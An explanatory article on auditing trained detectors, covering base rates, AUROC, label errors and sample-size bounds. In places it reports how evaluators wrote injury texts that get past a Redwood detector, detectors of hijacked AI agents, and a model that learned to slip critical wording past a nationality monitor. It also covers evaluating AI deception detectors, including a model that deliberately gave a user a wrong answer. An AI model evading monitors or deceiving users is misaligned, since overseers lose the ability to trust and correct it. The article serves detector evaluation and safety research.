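# How to audit a trained detector for the one property it is meant to detect, and what such an audit can establish

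## What does an audit of a single-property detector try to establish?

A detector is a classifier trained to answer one yes-or-no question about each input, such as whether a patient is developing sepsis, whether a message is an attempt at fraud, or whether a machine wrote an essay. The property it is trained to detect is called the target property. In an audit, someone other than the detector's makers runs it on inputs for which the right answer is already known and counts its mistakes. The count is easy to misread, because a detector's alarms can be correct 99% of the time in one setting and 9% of the time in another.

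### From a score to a flag

Most detectors give each input a score, usually between 0 and 1, and whoever deploys the detector picks a threshold. The detector flags inputs that score above the threshold.

A detector's developers choose its threshold, and they sometimes accept many false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, trained a detector to recognise when the next sentence of a story injures a character (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). They used it to filter the output of a story-writing model, flagging everything that scored above roughly 0.002. At that threshold the detector also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but this mattered little because the story-writing model could produce replacements.

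An auditor compares the detector's answer on each test case with a reference label, the answer that the audit treats as correct. Each case then falls into one of four cells.

| | Input has the property | Input lacks the property |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP), a false alarm |
| Detector does not flag it | false negative (FN), a miss | true negative (TN) |

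The usual measures are ratios of these counts. Medical papers call recall "sensitivity" and precision "positive predictive value", but the arithmetic is the same.

| Measure | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of inputs with the property that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Miss rate | share of inputs with the property that the detector fails to flag | FN / (TP + FN), or 1 − recall |
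| False alarm rate | share of inputs without the property that the detector flags | FP / (FP + TN) |
| Precision | share of flagged inputs that have the property | TP / (TP + FP) |
| Base rate | share of all inputs that have the property | (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) |

Recall, the miss rate and the false alarm rate each use counts from only one column of the outcome table. Precision uses the top row, which has counts from both columns, so it depends on how many inputs each column holds.

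### One detector, two base rates

A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate runs on 100,000 inputs in each of two cases. In the first, half of the inputs have the property, as in many test sets. In the second, one in 1,000 does.

| | Half have the property | One in 1,000 has it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with the property | 50,000 | 100 |
| of which flagged | 47,500 | 95 |
| Inputs without the property | 50,000 | 99,900 |
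| of which flagged | 500 | 999 |
| Precision | 47,500 / 48,000 = 99.0% | 95 / 1,094 = 8.7% |

Nothing about the detector has changed. In the second population there are simply so many inputs without the property that 1% of them outnumber everything the detector could correctly find. The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

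*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) divides recall by the false alarm rate to get the likelihood ratio, which is 95 in the example. For flags to be right at least half the time, this ratio must be at least (1 − base rate) / base rate. That is 99 at a base rate of 1% and 999 at a base rate of one in 1,000, where a detector with 95% recall could raise at most about one false alarm in every 1,050 inputs without the property. Pollanen applies this to COMPAS, a tool that rates criminal defendants. In data from one Florida county, its "high risk" flag for violence had a likelihood ratio of 4.3 and a precision of 47%, at a base rate of 17.3%. With the same ratio, precision would be 12% at a base rate of 3%, which is more typical of violent re-arrest before trial.

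Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in computer networks in 2000, and Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still had no clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate entails. Measurements of the effect in real data are scarcer, because people who use a detector to find rare things usually have no other way of knowing which finds are real. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested a fixed rule (not a trained detector, though the arithmetic is identical) that looks for economic announcements in the price record of stock-index futures by accepting any sudden large move. They could check its finds against official calendars. The rule's precision was 100% on the US Federal Reserve's meeting dates, 91% on the first Friday of each month, where the base rate was 82%, and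 18% on a broad range of business days, where the base rate was 10.5%.

The 100% result is no evidence about false alarms, because every date in that pool was a real announcement and a rule that accepted everything would also have scored 100%. For the third pool, the formula gives 17.7% using that pool's own base rate and recall, whereas averaging the two good results would have led someone to expect about 95%.

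Recall and the false alarm rate carry over to a new population better than precision does, but they also vary. By Huang and colleagues' counts, recall was 90% on the Federal Reserve dates and about two thirds in the other two pools. The false alarm rate depends on which inputs without the property the auditor collects. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studied detectors that read the record of an AI agent's actions for signs that an attacker has taken control of it. The study held the base rate at 2% and varied only the share of harmless sessions that resemble attacks, and precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. So an auditor who reports an error rate has to describe the test population, the set of inputs from which the cases were drawn, including both the harmless and the harmful inputs.

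### AUROC and the missing threshold

Many evaluations lead with a single figure, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random input with the property scores higher than a random input without it, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(score with property > score without) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

An AUROC of 0.5 means the detector ranks inputs no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. AUROC always compares one positive input with one negative input, so it does not depend on the base rate. If the detector in the worked example gave only two scores, one for flagged inputs and one for the rest, its AUROC would be 0.97 in both populations, although its precision is 99% in one and 8.7% in the other. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, construct a similar pair of cohorts using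 ten score levels. Both cohorts have the same 100 positive cases, but the second has nineteen times as many negatives as the first. AUROC is 0.934 in both, while precision averaged across thresholds drops from 0.918 to 0.463. One of the hijacking detectors had an AUROC of 0.879 but a precision of only 7.6% when 2% of sessions were under attack, so an analyst would have received about twelve false alerts for each true one.

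Researchers disagree about whether AUROC is misleading when the property is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC curves deceive readers in this case. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reply that there are no grounds to call AUROC misleading, because it correctly measures how well scores separate the two groups at any base rate. They add that AUROC is an incomplete measure of performance and that no value of it makes a model useful. These limits matter more for an audit, because users act on flags and AUROC contains no information about the threshold for flagging an input. Dividing every score by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, even if no input then reached the threshold.

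A milder form of this happens in practice. In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and related harms. On English texts about gambling harm, the service's risk score ranked every harmful text above every harmless one (an AUROC of 1.000), so some threshold on that score would have sorted the set without error. But the service's rule for recommending action missed 14.4% of the harmful texts.

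An audit therefore has to name the threshold, or the decision rule, that the detector will run with. The right threshold depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Performing extensive surgery on everyone with an estimate above 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour treated, and clinicians in different countries favoured thresholds from 5% to 40%. An auditor can report the miss rate and the false alarm rate at the chosen threshold, but cannot determine from them which mistake is worse.

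### Three claims that need different evidence

An audit can support an *error-rate claim*, which states that the detector's miss rate and false alarm rate are below given values for a fixed population of inputs and a fixed threshold. The evidence is a random sample from that population with reference labels, and the sample's size limits how low a rate the auditor can assert.

A *property claim* is the stronger claim that the detector responds to the target property and not to a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the property in the data and that the detector uses in its place. To support this claim, the auditor needs cases where one occurs without the other. Tuzhykov used pairs of texts, each made up of a harmful message and a version that keeps the sender, the opening and most of the words but drops the request for money, the pressure and the secrecy. The service classified both texts correctly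 in 139 of 149 pairs.

The *search claim* is that a determined person with a stated amount of time and access does not find an input on which the detector fails. The evidence for it is the record of a serious attempt to find one.

The injury detector shows how much the error-rate claim and the search claim can differ. Ziegler and colleagues collected 100,033 fresh story snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury, and the detector missed two or three of those, depending on the version, for a miss rate of about 0.1%. Yet contractors with a tool that suggested word substitutions needed only 13 minutes on average to write an injury that got past the original version, and 26 minutes for the version trained on such attacks for three rounds. In one successful text, the only sign that a character had lost a hand was a companion's remark that the remaining hand was the character's only one. These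 results are compatible because the miss rate measures how often the detector misses injuries in the sampled population, and inputs that almost never occur there by chance can still be easy to write on purpose.

A failed search is weak evidence about error rates, too. If a detector flags everything, a search for misses will find none. Whether a search fails also depends on who does it. The Redwood researchers used different heuristics from their contractors and constructed more blatant injuries that the detector still let through.

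Low error rates do not establish the property claim, because a detector that relies on a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the property, also makes few errors as long as the two occur together. Abbasi and colleagues' detector reached an AUROC of 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo, a public benchmark of test cases. When they trained it and their other detectors on a different benchmark, none ranked the AgentDojo sessions better than chance (0.47 to 0.52). This failure to transfer does not prove that the detectors relied on a shortcut, since the two benchmarks also differ in their tools and in what counts as an attack. But a shortcut is the likelier explanation, because the researchers also found that surface content, such as fixed attack phrases, was enough to separate the classes within each benchmark.

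The inference also fails in the other direction. In the gambling texts, the score separated harmful messages from harmless ones on the same topic, as one would hope from a detector that tracks the property, but the miss rate was still 14.4%. A detector might also track the property through all ordinary phrasing and still fail on an indirect hint about a missing hand. People who search only for misses would never notice that an injury detector responds to mentions of blood, because the texts that reveal this mention blood but involve no injury.

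Published evaluations mostly supply evidence for the error-rate claim. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or anomalous agents. Six reported no test on data from a second source, and only one tested its detector against attackers who adapt to it. Even the error rates came from test sets in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases.

### What is easier about a narrow detector, and what is not

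A detector seems easier to audit than a general-purpose model. A chatbot produces open-ended text on any subject, so graders must decide for each task what a good answer would be. A detector has only one question and one output, so every test case is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative, and two error rates summarise the results. Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries as the property to detect partly because people without special training can recognise a failure.

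A single property often covers several kinds of case. Tuzhykov asked whether a moderator should be alerted to a message, and had to decide that a victim's message counts as harmful if it describes a scam in progress but not if the scam is over. Across all languages combined, the service he tested flagged 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of third-party reports of ongoing harm, a difference that a single recall figure would have hidden. He sent those reports without using the setting that the service offers for them.

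A one-bit output also does not shrink the range of possible inputs. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) considers an auditor who wants the miss rate and the false alarm rate of a black-box classifier, and who cannot rule out that its makers trained on the test set. Talwar proves that the auditor can estimate these rates accurately from the answers on that set alone only if a fairly small number of distinct inputs makes up nearly the whole population. Otherwise a classifier that had memorised the test cases would look the same as one that works. Questions to a transit company's help desk may be repetitive enough to meet this condition, but stories are too varied. For certain kinds of problem, the auditor can partly overcome this limit by running the classifier on new inputs, even without labels for them.

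The auditor also has to identify which version of the detector was tested. New releases of Tuteliq Detect came out almost daily during Tuzhykov's study, and the company's documentation described a different version from the one customers could call. The error rates he measured are for one release, identified by its version string.

According to that documentation, none of its figures comes from a third party, so an outside audit was worth having. An audit is independent to the extent that the makers do not control the test cases, the reference labels, the decision rule or the publication of a bad result, and have not seen the cases beforehand. Readers therefore need to know which parts of the test the makers could influence. Tuzhykov wrote his own specification for the cases and took none from the company's data, but he ran them through the company's evaluation software, and a third firm,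 ImproveIT Solutions, commissioned and paid for the work.

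## How does the auditor know which cases really have the property?

If the reference labels are wrong, the detector's measured error rates will be wrong too. Careful readers can supply the labels for some properties, but researchers disagree about whether anyone can yet label cases for others, such as whether an AI system is trying to deceive its user.

### From a word to a label

The auditor starts with a written definition of the property, which is usually incomplete once people apply it. ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, has a validation set of 50,000 photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 kinds of object. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all of them with a team of seven people they had trained. Before labelling anything, each team member looked through the images of a class, wrote a working definition in a shared table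 and settled unclear points with the researchers.

The researchers had assumed that earlier studies of ImageNet's faults would let them write reliable guidelines in advance, but new borderline cases kept turning up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face. Their original instruction was to mark every visible object, but some objects covered only a few dozen pixels, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. They changed the rule to mark only objects that stand out on first viewing. Because the guidelines had changed, the team had to go back over images it had already labelled.

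The auditor has to decide which cases count as having the property. Under Tuzhykov's rule, for example, a victim's message counts as harmful only while the scam is in progress. A detector could be right under that rule and wrong under another. The auditor should fix such rules before seeing the detector's answers, since otherwise it is easy to settle doubtful cases in the detector's favour. The auditor then writes labelling instructions that cover what material to look at and what to do when unsure, with examples of cases that count and cases that don't.

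Several people should label each case independently, so that the auditor can measure how far they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when the property is rare. Suppose two people label 1,000 messages, each marks 20 as fraud, and only 10 of these are the same. They agree on 980 messages, or 98%, yet they disagree on 20 of the 30 that either of them marked. Cohen's kappa allows for agreement that would occur by chance:

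κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept their own number of yes and no answers but assigned them to cases at random. Here it is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.961, so κ = (0.980 − 0.961) / (1 − 0.961) = 0.49. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two labellers. It uses the share of labeller pairs who agree, averaged over cases, and computes chance agreement from everyone's pooled answers.

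A low kappa can mean that the definition is vague, that people were careless, or that they lacked the information they needed. *Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) reports a case that looks like a lack of information. Nine people read the text of 29 sessions with an AI model and judged whether it had complied with its instructions. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.13, and their majority vote identified none of the sessions in which the model had really completed the behaviour. A tenth person, who could also read the log of the model's actions, was the only one to come close to the true share of such sessions. More people reading only the text would probably not have helped.

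A high kappa does not prove that the labels are right, because labellers can share a mistake. Volkov and colleagues note that their whole team had a European background and might misjudge unfamiliar objects such as the abaya. A majority vote can correct one labeller's random slip, but not a bias that most labellers share.

The auditor also needs a rule for cases on which the labellers still disagree. An expert can decide them, if one is available. Dropping them makes the test easier than real use, where such cases will occur. The auditor can also compute the result twice, counting the undecided cases first as having the property and then as lacking it. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) did this for 1,892 ImageNet images, 59 of them undecided, and the share with wrong labels varied only between 60% and 63%.

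### What a 1% label error does to recall

Suppose 100 of 10,000 test cases have the property and the labels are wrong 1% of the time in both directions.

| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Has the property (100) | 99 | 1 |
| Lacks the property (9,900) | 99 | 9,801 |

A perfect detector flags exactly the 100 cases in the top row. But 198 cases have a positive label, and the detector flags only 99 of those, so its measured recall is 50%, even though its measured precision is 99%. If half of the 10,000 cases had the property, the same rate of label error would leave measured recall at 99%.

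The base-rate effect also applies to the labelling process, which is itself a detector. With 99% recall, a 1% false alarm rate and a base rate of 1%, its precision is only 50%, so half the cases it labels positive don't have the property. A perfect detector won't flag that half, so its recall measured against these labels will appear to be 50%.

Label errors can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose the makers trained it on labels from the same people, and it learned their mistakes and now flags exactly the 198 cases with positive labels. The auditor would then measure 100% recall and no false alarms, although half of the flags are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found a milder version of this in image classifiers. On mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more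 often than smaller models did, and they scored worse than the smaller models once people had corrected the labels.

When the property is rare, an expert can recheck every positive label. In the example there are 198 of these, and removing the 99 wrong ones brings the perfect detector's recall back to 100%. Rechecking only the cases where the detector and the labels disagree would take less work, but it finds only the label errors that count against the detector. The detector that copied its labellers would agree with every label, so the expert would recheck none of them.

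### How often labels are wrong

Northcutt and colleagues estimated label errors in ten widely used test sets. A program flagged labels that conflicted with a trained classifier's predictions, and five paid workers reviewed each flagged case, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it. The error rate averaged 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for sketches. It was 2.9% for film reviews labelled positive or negative, and about 6% for ImageNet. These figures are lower bounds because nobody checked the labels that the program had not flagged.

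When Volkov and colleagues looked at every ImageNet image, they found about 12% of the original labels wrong, twice the earlier figure, although they had also revised some class definitions. Guo compared their work with an older relabelling of the same images and found that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong according to one and 15.7% according to the other. The two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. Medical test sets can have even more errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes using automated agents to recompute the answers in a benchmark of clinical calculations. At least 27.3% of the 1,047 test cases were probably mislabelled, not counting 160 that the agents could not settle.

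Most of these test sets have many classes, and none was built around a rare property, so their error rates do not apply directly to auditing a detector. Still, the 1% error rate in the worked example is lower than the rate in eight of Northcutt and colleagues' ten test sets.

Wrong labels are more common when an auditor deliberately collects hard cases. Guo took the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, and found that 61% of those with a clear answer had a wrong label. By these figures, the set contains about a fifth of all mislabelled images but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. An auditor who builds a difficult test from other detectors' failures should therefore relabel the cases first. Careful selection by people may also help. For ImageNet-A, a published set of images that classifiers get wrong, human annotators picked out clear pictures after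 the automatic filter. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, a rate no higher than ImageNet's.

### Correcting a share for the errors of the test

Sometimes the auditor only needs to know how common the property is, and can afford nothing better than a quick, imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain. Positive results come from two sources, the cases with the property that the test catches and the cases without it that set off a false alarm:

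observed share = recall × true share + false alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the estimator:

true share = (observed share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

In the labelling example, the observed share is 1.98%, and the formula gives (0.0198 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01) = 1%, the correct share.

To correct for an imperfect test's errors, the auditor must know its recall and false alarm rate. Estimating these takes a validation sample with trustworthy labels, and both rates must also hold in the population of interest. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and given one false alarm among 32 uninfected women. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.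 It depends heavily on that one false alarm. Without it, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and with a second one it would have fallen below zero.

The same difficulty arises when language models do the labelling. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula in this setting. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the false alarm rate for one catalogue of films was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected estimates were negative. The formula also doesn't help if the judge finds nothing. In one batch described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge reported no defects, so the corrected estimate could not exceed zero, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects.

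The correction estimates what share of cases have the property, but it cannot identify which labels are wrong. It can still correct a recall figure if the auditor applies it separately to the flagged and unflagged cases. In the worked example, 99% of the flagged cases have a positive label, which the formula corrects to 100%. Only 1% of the unflagged cases have one, which the formula corrects to zero, so the corrected recall is 100%. This works only if the labellers make errors at the same rates in both groups. If the same confusing cases mislead both the labellers and the detector, the corrected figure will also be wrong.

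### Properties that nobody can observe directly

These methods all assume that someone who takes enough care can find out the right answer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this assumption currently fails for strategic deception. By this they mean a model's systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. An auditor of a deception detector needs examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The label depends on what the model believes and wants, and the researchers think that existing test sets do not establish either.

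The first difficulty is that misleading behaviour may be only a reflex. Research on animals distinguishes conditioned deception, an instinctive or learned response to a cue (an opossum playing dead), from tactical deception, in which the deceiver acts because of the effect on another's mind (a poker player bluffing). A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical.

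The same question arises with language models. Researchers trained a model to assess loan applications, using data that rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which gets past the monitor, but it may have no plan to conceal anything. If an auditor labels such cases as strategic deception, a detector that correctly ignores behaviour without such a plan will appear to miss them.

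Role-play makes labelling harder still. It is difficult to get a well-behaved assistant to deceive, so researchers often place it in a story. In a case from MASK, a public benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own upright posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK's rule labels the reply dishonest, but writing lines for a lying character does not deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use, and all but one judged most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real users. In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, announces a plan to build a bioweapon and demands a one-letter reply. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained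 that it was trying to disrupt the plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do.

The remaining difficulty is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Many tests establish a belief in one context and count a contradiction in another context as a lie. Smith and colleagues instructed Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the instruction had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which would make its false statement sincere. By their definition, a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behaviour. Observers of animals can use this approach because they know roughly what animals want. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because its goals are uncertain and its statements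 are nearly the only actions it takes in conversation.

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds and find each of them useful but insufficient:

- **Label by the model's written reasoning.** They accept this for current models when the reasoning states an intention to deceive. But the method labels all unstated deception as honest, so an auditor could not distinguish a deception detector from a detector of sentences about deception. Future models may also deceive without writing the plan down.
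- **Train a model to lie or to hold a known belief.** Training changes what a model does without necessarily changing what it believes, so researchers still have to test for the belief. If they also train the model to hide it, they lose much of the behaviour that would reveal it.
- **Study natural behaviour.** An agent that cheats on a programming task takes actions, which can contradict what it says. Smith and colleagues are fairly hopeful about this approach, but natural cases have more competing explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in them at all.
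- **Hope that detectors trained on simple lies generalise.** They might, but without labelled examples of strategic deception nobody can check. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, had little success even with unfamiliar kinds of ordinary lie.
- **Detect known falsehoods, whatever the motive.** These are easier to produce than strategic deception. But a model can learn to give false answers by reflex, it is unclear whether fiction counts as false, and prompts can still change beliefs.

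They do not think the problem is insurmountable, and they expect better test cases to come from research into how a model's beliefs persist across contexts.

### A narrower target

The best reply to this argument is to defend the last workaround by appealing to the definition of a lie. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. *Telling FIBS* (2026) gives a more exact definition, under which a transcript contains a knowing falsehood if the model's final reply asserts at least one statement that the model believes, in that context, to be false. Intent doesn't matter, so an instructed lie counts, and the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the model was scheming or obeying.

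Auditors still have to establish what the model believes, but this looks feasible for many plain facts. They can ask the model about a fact in different words, without any pressure to lie, and check that its answers are consistent. *Telling FIBS* also accepts evidence from training, if the model could have done well on its training data only by learning the fact.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. This assumes that the instruction doesn't change what the model believes, which is reasonable for common facts but much less so for a model's claims about its own identity.

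Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, applied the belief requirement at the UK's AI Security Institute. They found that existing "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave, often failed to show the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. They then built 13 new ones, confirmed the hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning, and showed that the beliefs carried over to new tasks. This is good evidence that the narrower target can be labelled, at least for models that reason in writing. The researchers point out that their method favours beliefs that are visible in the reasoning, which partly explains why the detector that reads the reasoning did best in their tests.

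A model can mislead people using only true statements, and *Telling FIBS* explicitly excludes such cases from its narrower target. An auditor who adopts this definition can report how well a detector finds known falsehoods, but cannot call the result a miss rate for deception.

### The choice of label can change which detector wins

Shin compared two detectors on the same 720 replies from AI companions. Half of the replies came from prompts designed to induce flattery, emotional dependence or invented memories, and the other half came from matched neutral prompts. Each reply had an *exposure* label, which recorded whether the prompt was designed to induce the trait, and a *manifestation* label, which recorded whether the trait appeared in the reply. Only 61% of the replies to the inducing prompts showed the trait.

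For one detector, Shin computed a score from the internal activity of a small model with 146 million parameters. The other detector was a large general-purpose model acting as a judge. When the judge ran in its normal mode, answering only yes or no, the small detector did better than the judge on exposure but worse on manifestation.

| Output of the two detectors | Label | Small detector (AUROC) | Large judge (AUROC) |
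|---|---|---|---|
| Small detector gives a score, judge gives yes or no | Exposure | 0.804 | 0.718 |
| | Manifestation | 0.690 | 0.811 |
| Both give a score | Exposure | 0.804 | 0.834 |
| | Manifestation | 0.690 | 0.958 |
| Both give yes or no | Exposure | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| | Manifestation | 0.660 | 0.811 |

Whether the reversal appears depends on the output format. When both detectors give the same kind of output, they are statistically indistinguishable on exposure, and the judge is clearly better on manifestation. But in every format, switching from exposure to manifestation moves the gap between them by about 0.2 in the judge's favour.

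Exposure labels require no extra work, since the researcher wrote the prompts and knows which reply came from which. But they record which prompt produced a reply, not whether the reply shows the trait, and this difference can be as damaging as ordinary label error. A perfect detector of the trait would appear to have a recall of only 61% if scored against exposure labels. The manifestation labels are closer to what most users would want to know, but they came from a single AI judge and no human checked them. Shin cautions that the large judge's lead on manifestation may therefore be partly agreement between two similar models.

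## How many test cases does a reliability claim need?

Even with perfect labels, an auditor can test the detector on only a sample of inputs, and a poor detector can do well on a small sample by luck. The sample size needed depends on how low an error rate the auditor wants to claim and how rare the property is.

### No misses in n cases

Suppose an auditor draws n inputs at random from those that have the target property, and the detector flags all of them. If its true miss rate is p, it flags any one such input with probability 1 − p, and all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the miss rate at which this clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

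(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a detector flags all n positive cases in a test, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Flagging 300 cases out of 300 supports a claim that the miss rate is below 1%. To claim a miss rate below 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 positive cases without a miss (2,995, to be exact). At 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6/n.

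The 95% means that if the true miss rate is 0.1% or more, at most one such test in 20 would show no misses. It doesn't mean that a detector that passed has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the detector was to be good enough before the test.

Good detectors often fail a test that allows no misses. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, gets through 2,995 cases without a miss only 22% of the time. Even a detector with a 0.01% miss rate fails about a quarter of the time.

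### A few misses

When the detector misses k of the n cases, the auditor can use the exact binomial interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper limit is the miss rate at which k or fewer misses would happen only 5% of the time:

P(0 misses) + P(1 miss) + … + P(k misses) = 0.05, where P(i misses) = C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. With k = 0, the equation reduces to the one above. A two-sided 95% interval uses 2.5% here instead of 5%, and setting the chance of k or more misses to 2.5% gives its lower limit. The usual "plus or minus" formula, based on the normal distribution, doesn't work for such small counts, because it gives an interval of zero width when there are no misses.

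| Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate (95%) | Cases needed to claim less than 0.1% (95%) | Cases needed (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 4,742 | 6,636 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 6,294 | 8,403 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 7,752 | 10,042 |

By this calculation, the injury detector that missed two of 2,447 injuries could have a true miss rate of up to 0.26%, although its observed rate was below 0.1%.

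Allowing some misses requires a larger test but makes a good detector more likely to pass. If the auditor plans for about 17,000 cases and accepts up to ten misses, the detector with a 0.05% miss rate passes 77% of the time. The auditor has to choose the number of cases and the number of misses allowed in advance. Someone who plans for 2,995 cases, sees one miss and then extends the test to 4,742 gives the detector a second chance to pass. A detector exactly at the 0.1% limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

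### Rare properties and the elusion test

The 3,000 cases in the rule of three must all have the property. At a base rate of one in 1,000, an auditor has to label about three million random inputs to find that many, which would take 25,000 hours at 30 seconds each. The false alarm rate takes much less labeling to measure, because almost every random input lacks the property.

Lawyers face this problem when a court case requires them to hand over every relevant document in a large archive. A classifier flags documents that are probably relevant, people read those, and the lawyers need to know how many relevant documents the classifier missed. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the unflagged documents and count the relevant ones. The elusion rate is the share of unflagged items that have the property.

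Suppose 1,000 of a million documents are relevant, and the detector has 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Not relevant | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The reviewers read all 10,940 flagged documents and find the 950 relevant ones. They then read 3,000 unflagged documents and find no relevant ones, which happens 86% of the time with these numbers. By the rule of three, the elusion rate is below 0.1%, but the 989,060 unflagged documents could still include about 989 relevant ones. The test therefore supports a recall of only 950/1,939, or 49%, although the true recall is 95%.

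An elusion rate below 0.1% is unimpressive here because only 0.1% of the whole archive was relevant. To support a claim of 90% recall, the reviewers would have to read about 28,000 unflagged documents without finding a relevant one. Because the unflagged documents include 50 relevant ones, the reviewers would find none in a sample of that size only 24% of the time.

### Ways to save labels

The easiest way to get 3,000 positive cases is to collect known ones, such as frauds that customers have reported. This works if the known cases resemble a random sample of all cases with the property. Often they don't, because someone had to notice them first, and a detector may miss the same cases that people miss.

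Alternatively, the auditor can sort inputs into bands by score and label more from the bands where positive cases are likely. Suppose that 45 of the 50 missed documents are among the 20,000 that scored just below the threshold. If reviewers read 2,000 of these and find four relevant ones, they can estimate that the band contains 40. Reading 2,000 documents from the entire unflagged pile would most likely have turned up none.

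The estimate is unbiased as long as the reviewers sample at random within each band and weight the results by band size. But the saving depends on misses clustering near the threshold. If the reviewers use their remaining 1,000 labels on the other 969,060 documents and find nothing, the rule of three still allows up to 2,907 misses there, about three times as many as the plain elusion test allowed overall. Sampling by score band therefore gives a better estimate of the likely number of misses than the plain test, but a higher upper bound. It is least informative about inputs that have the property but score very low, which may be the most important failures.

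Importance weighting takes this further by giving each input its own chance of selection. The auditor counts each miss in the sample as 1 divided by its chance of selection:

estimated misses = sum of 1/(chance of selection) over the misses found

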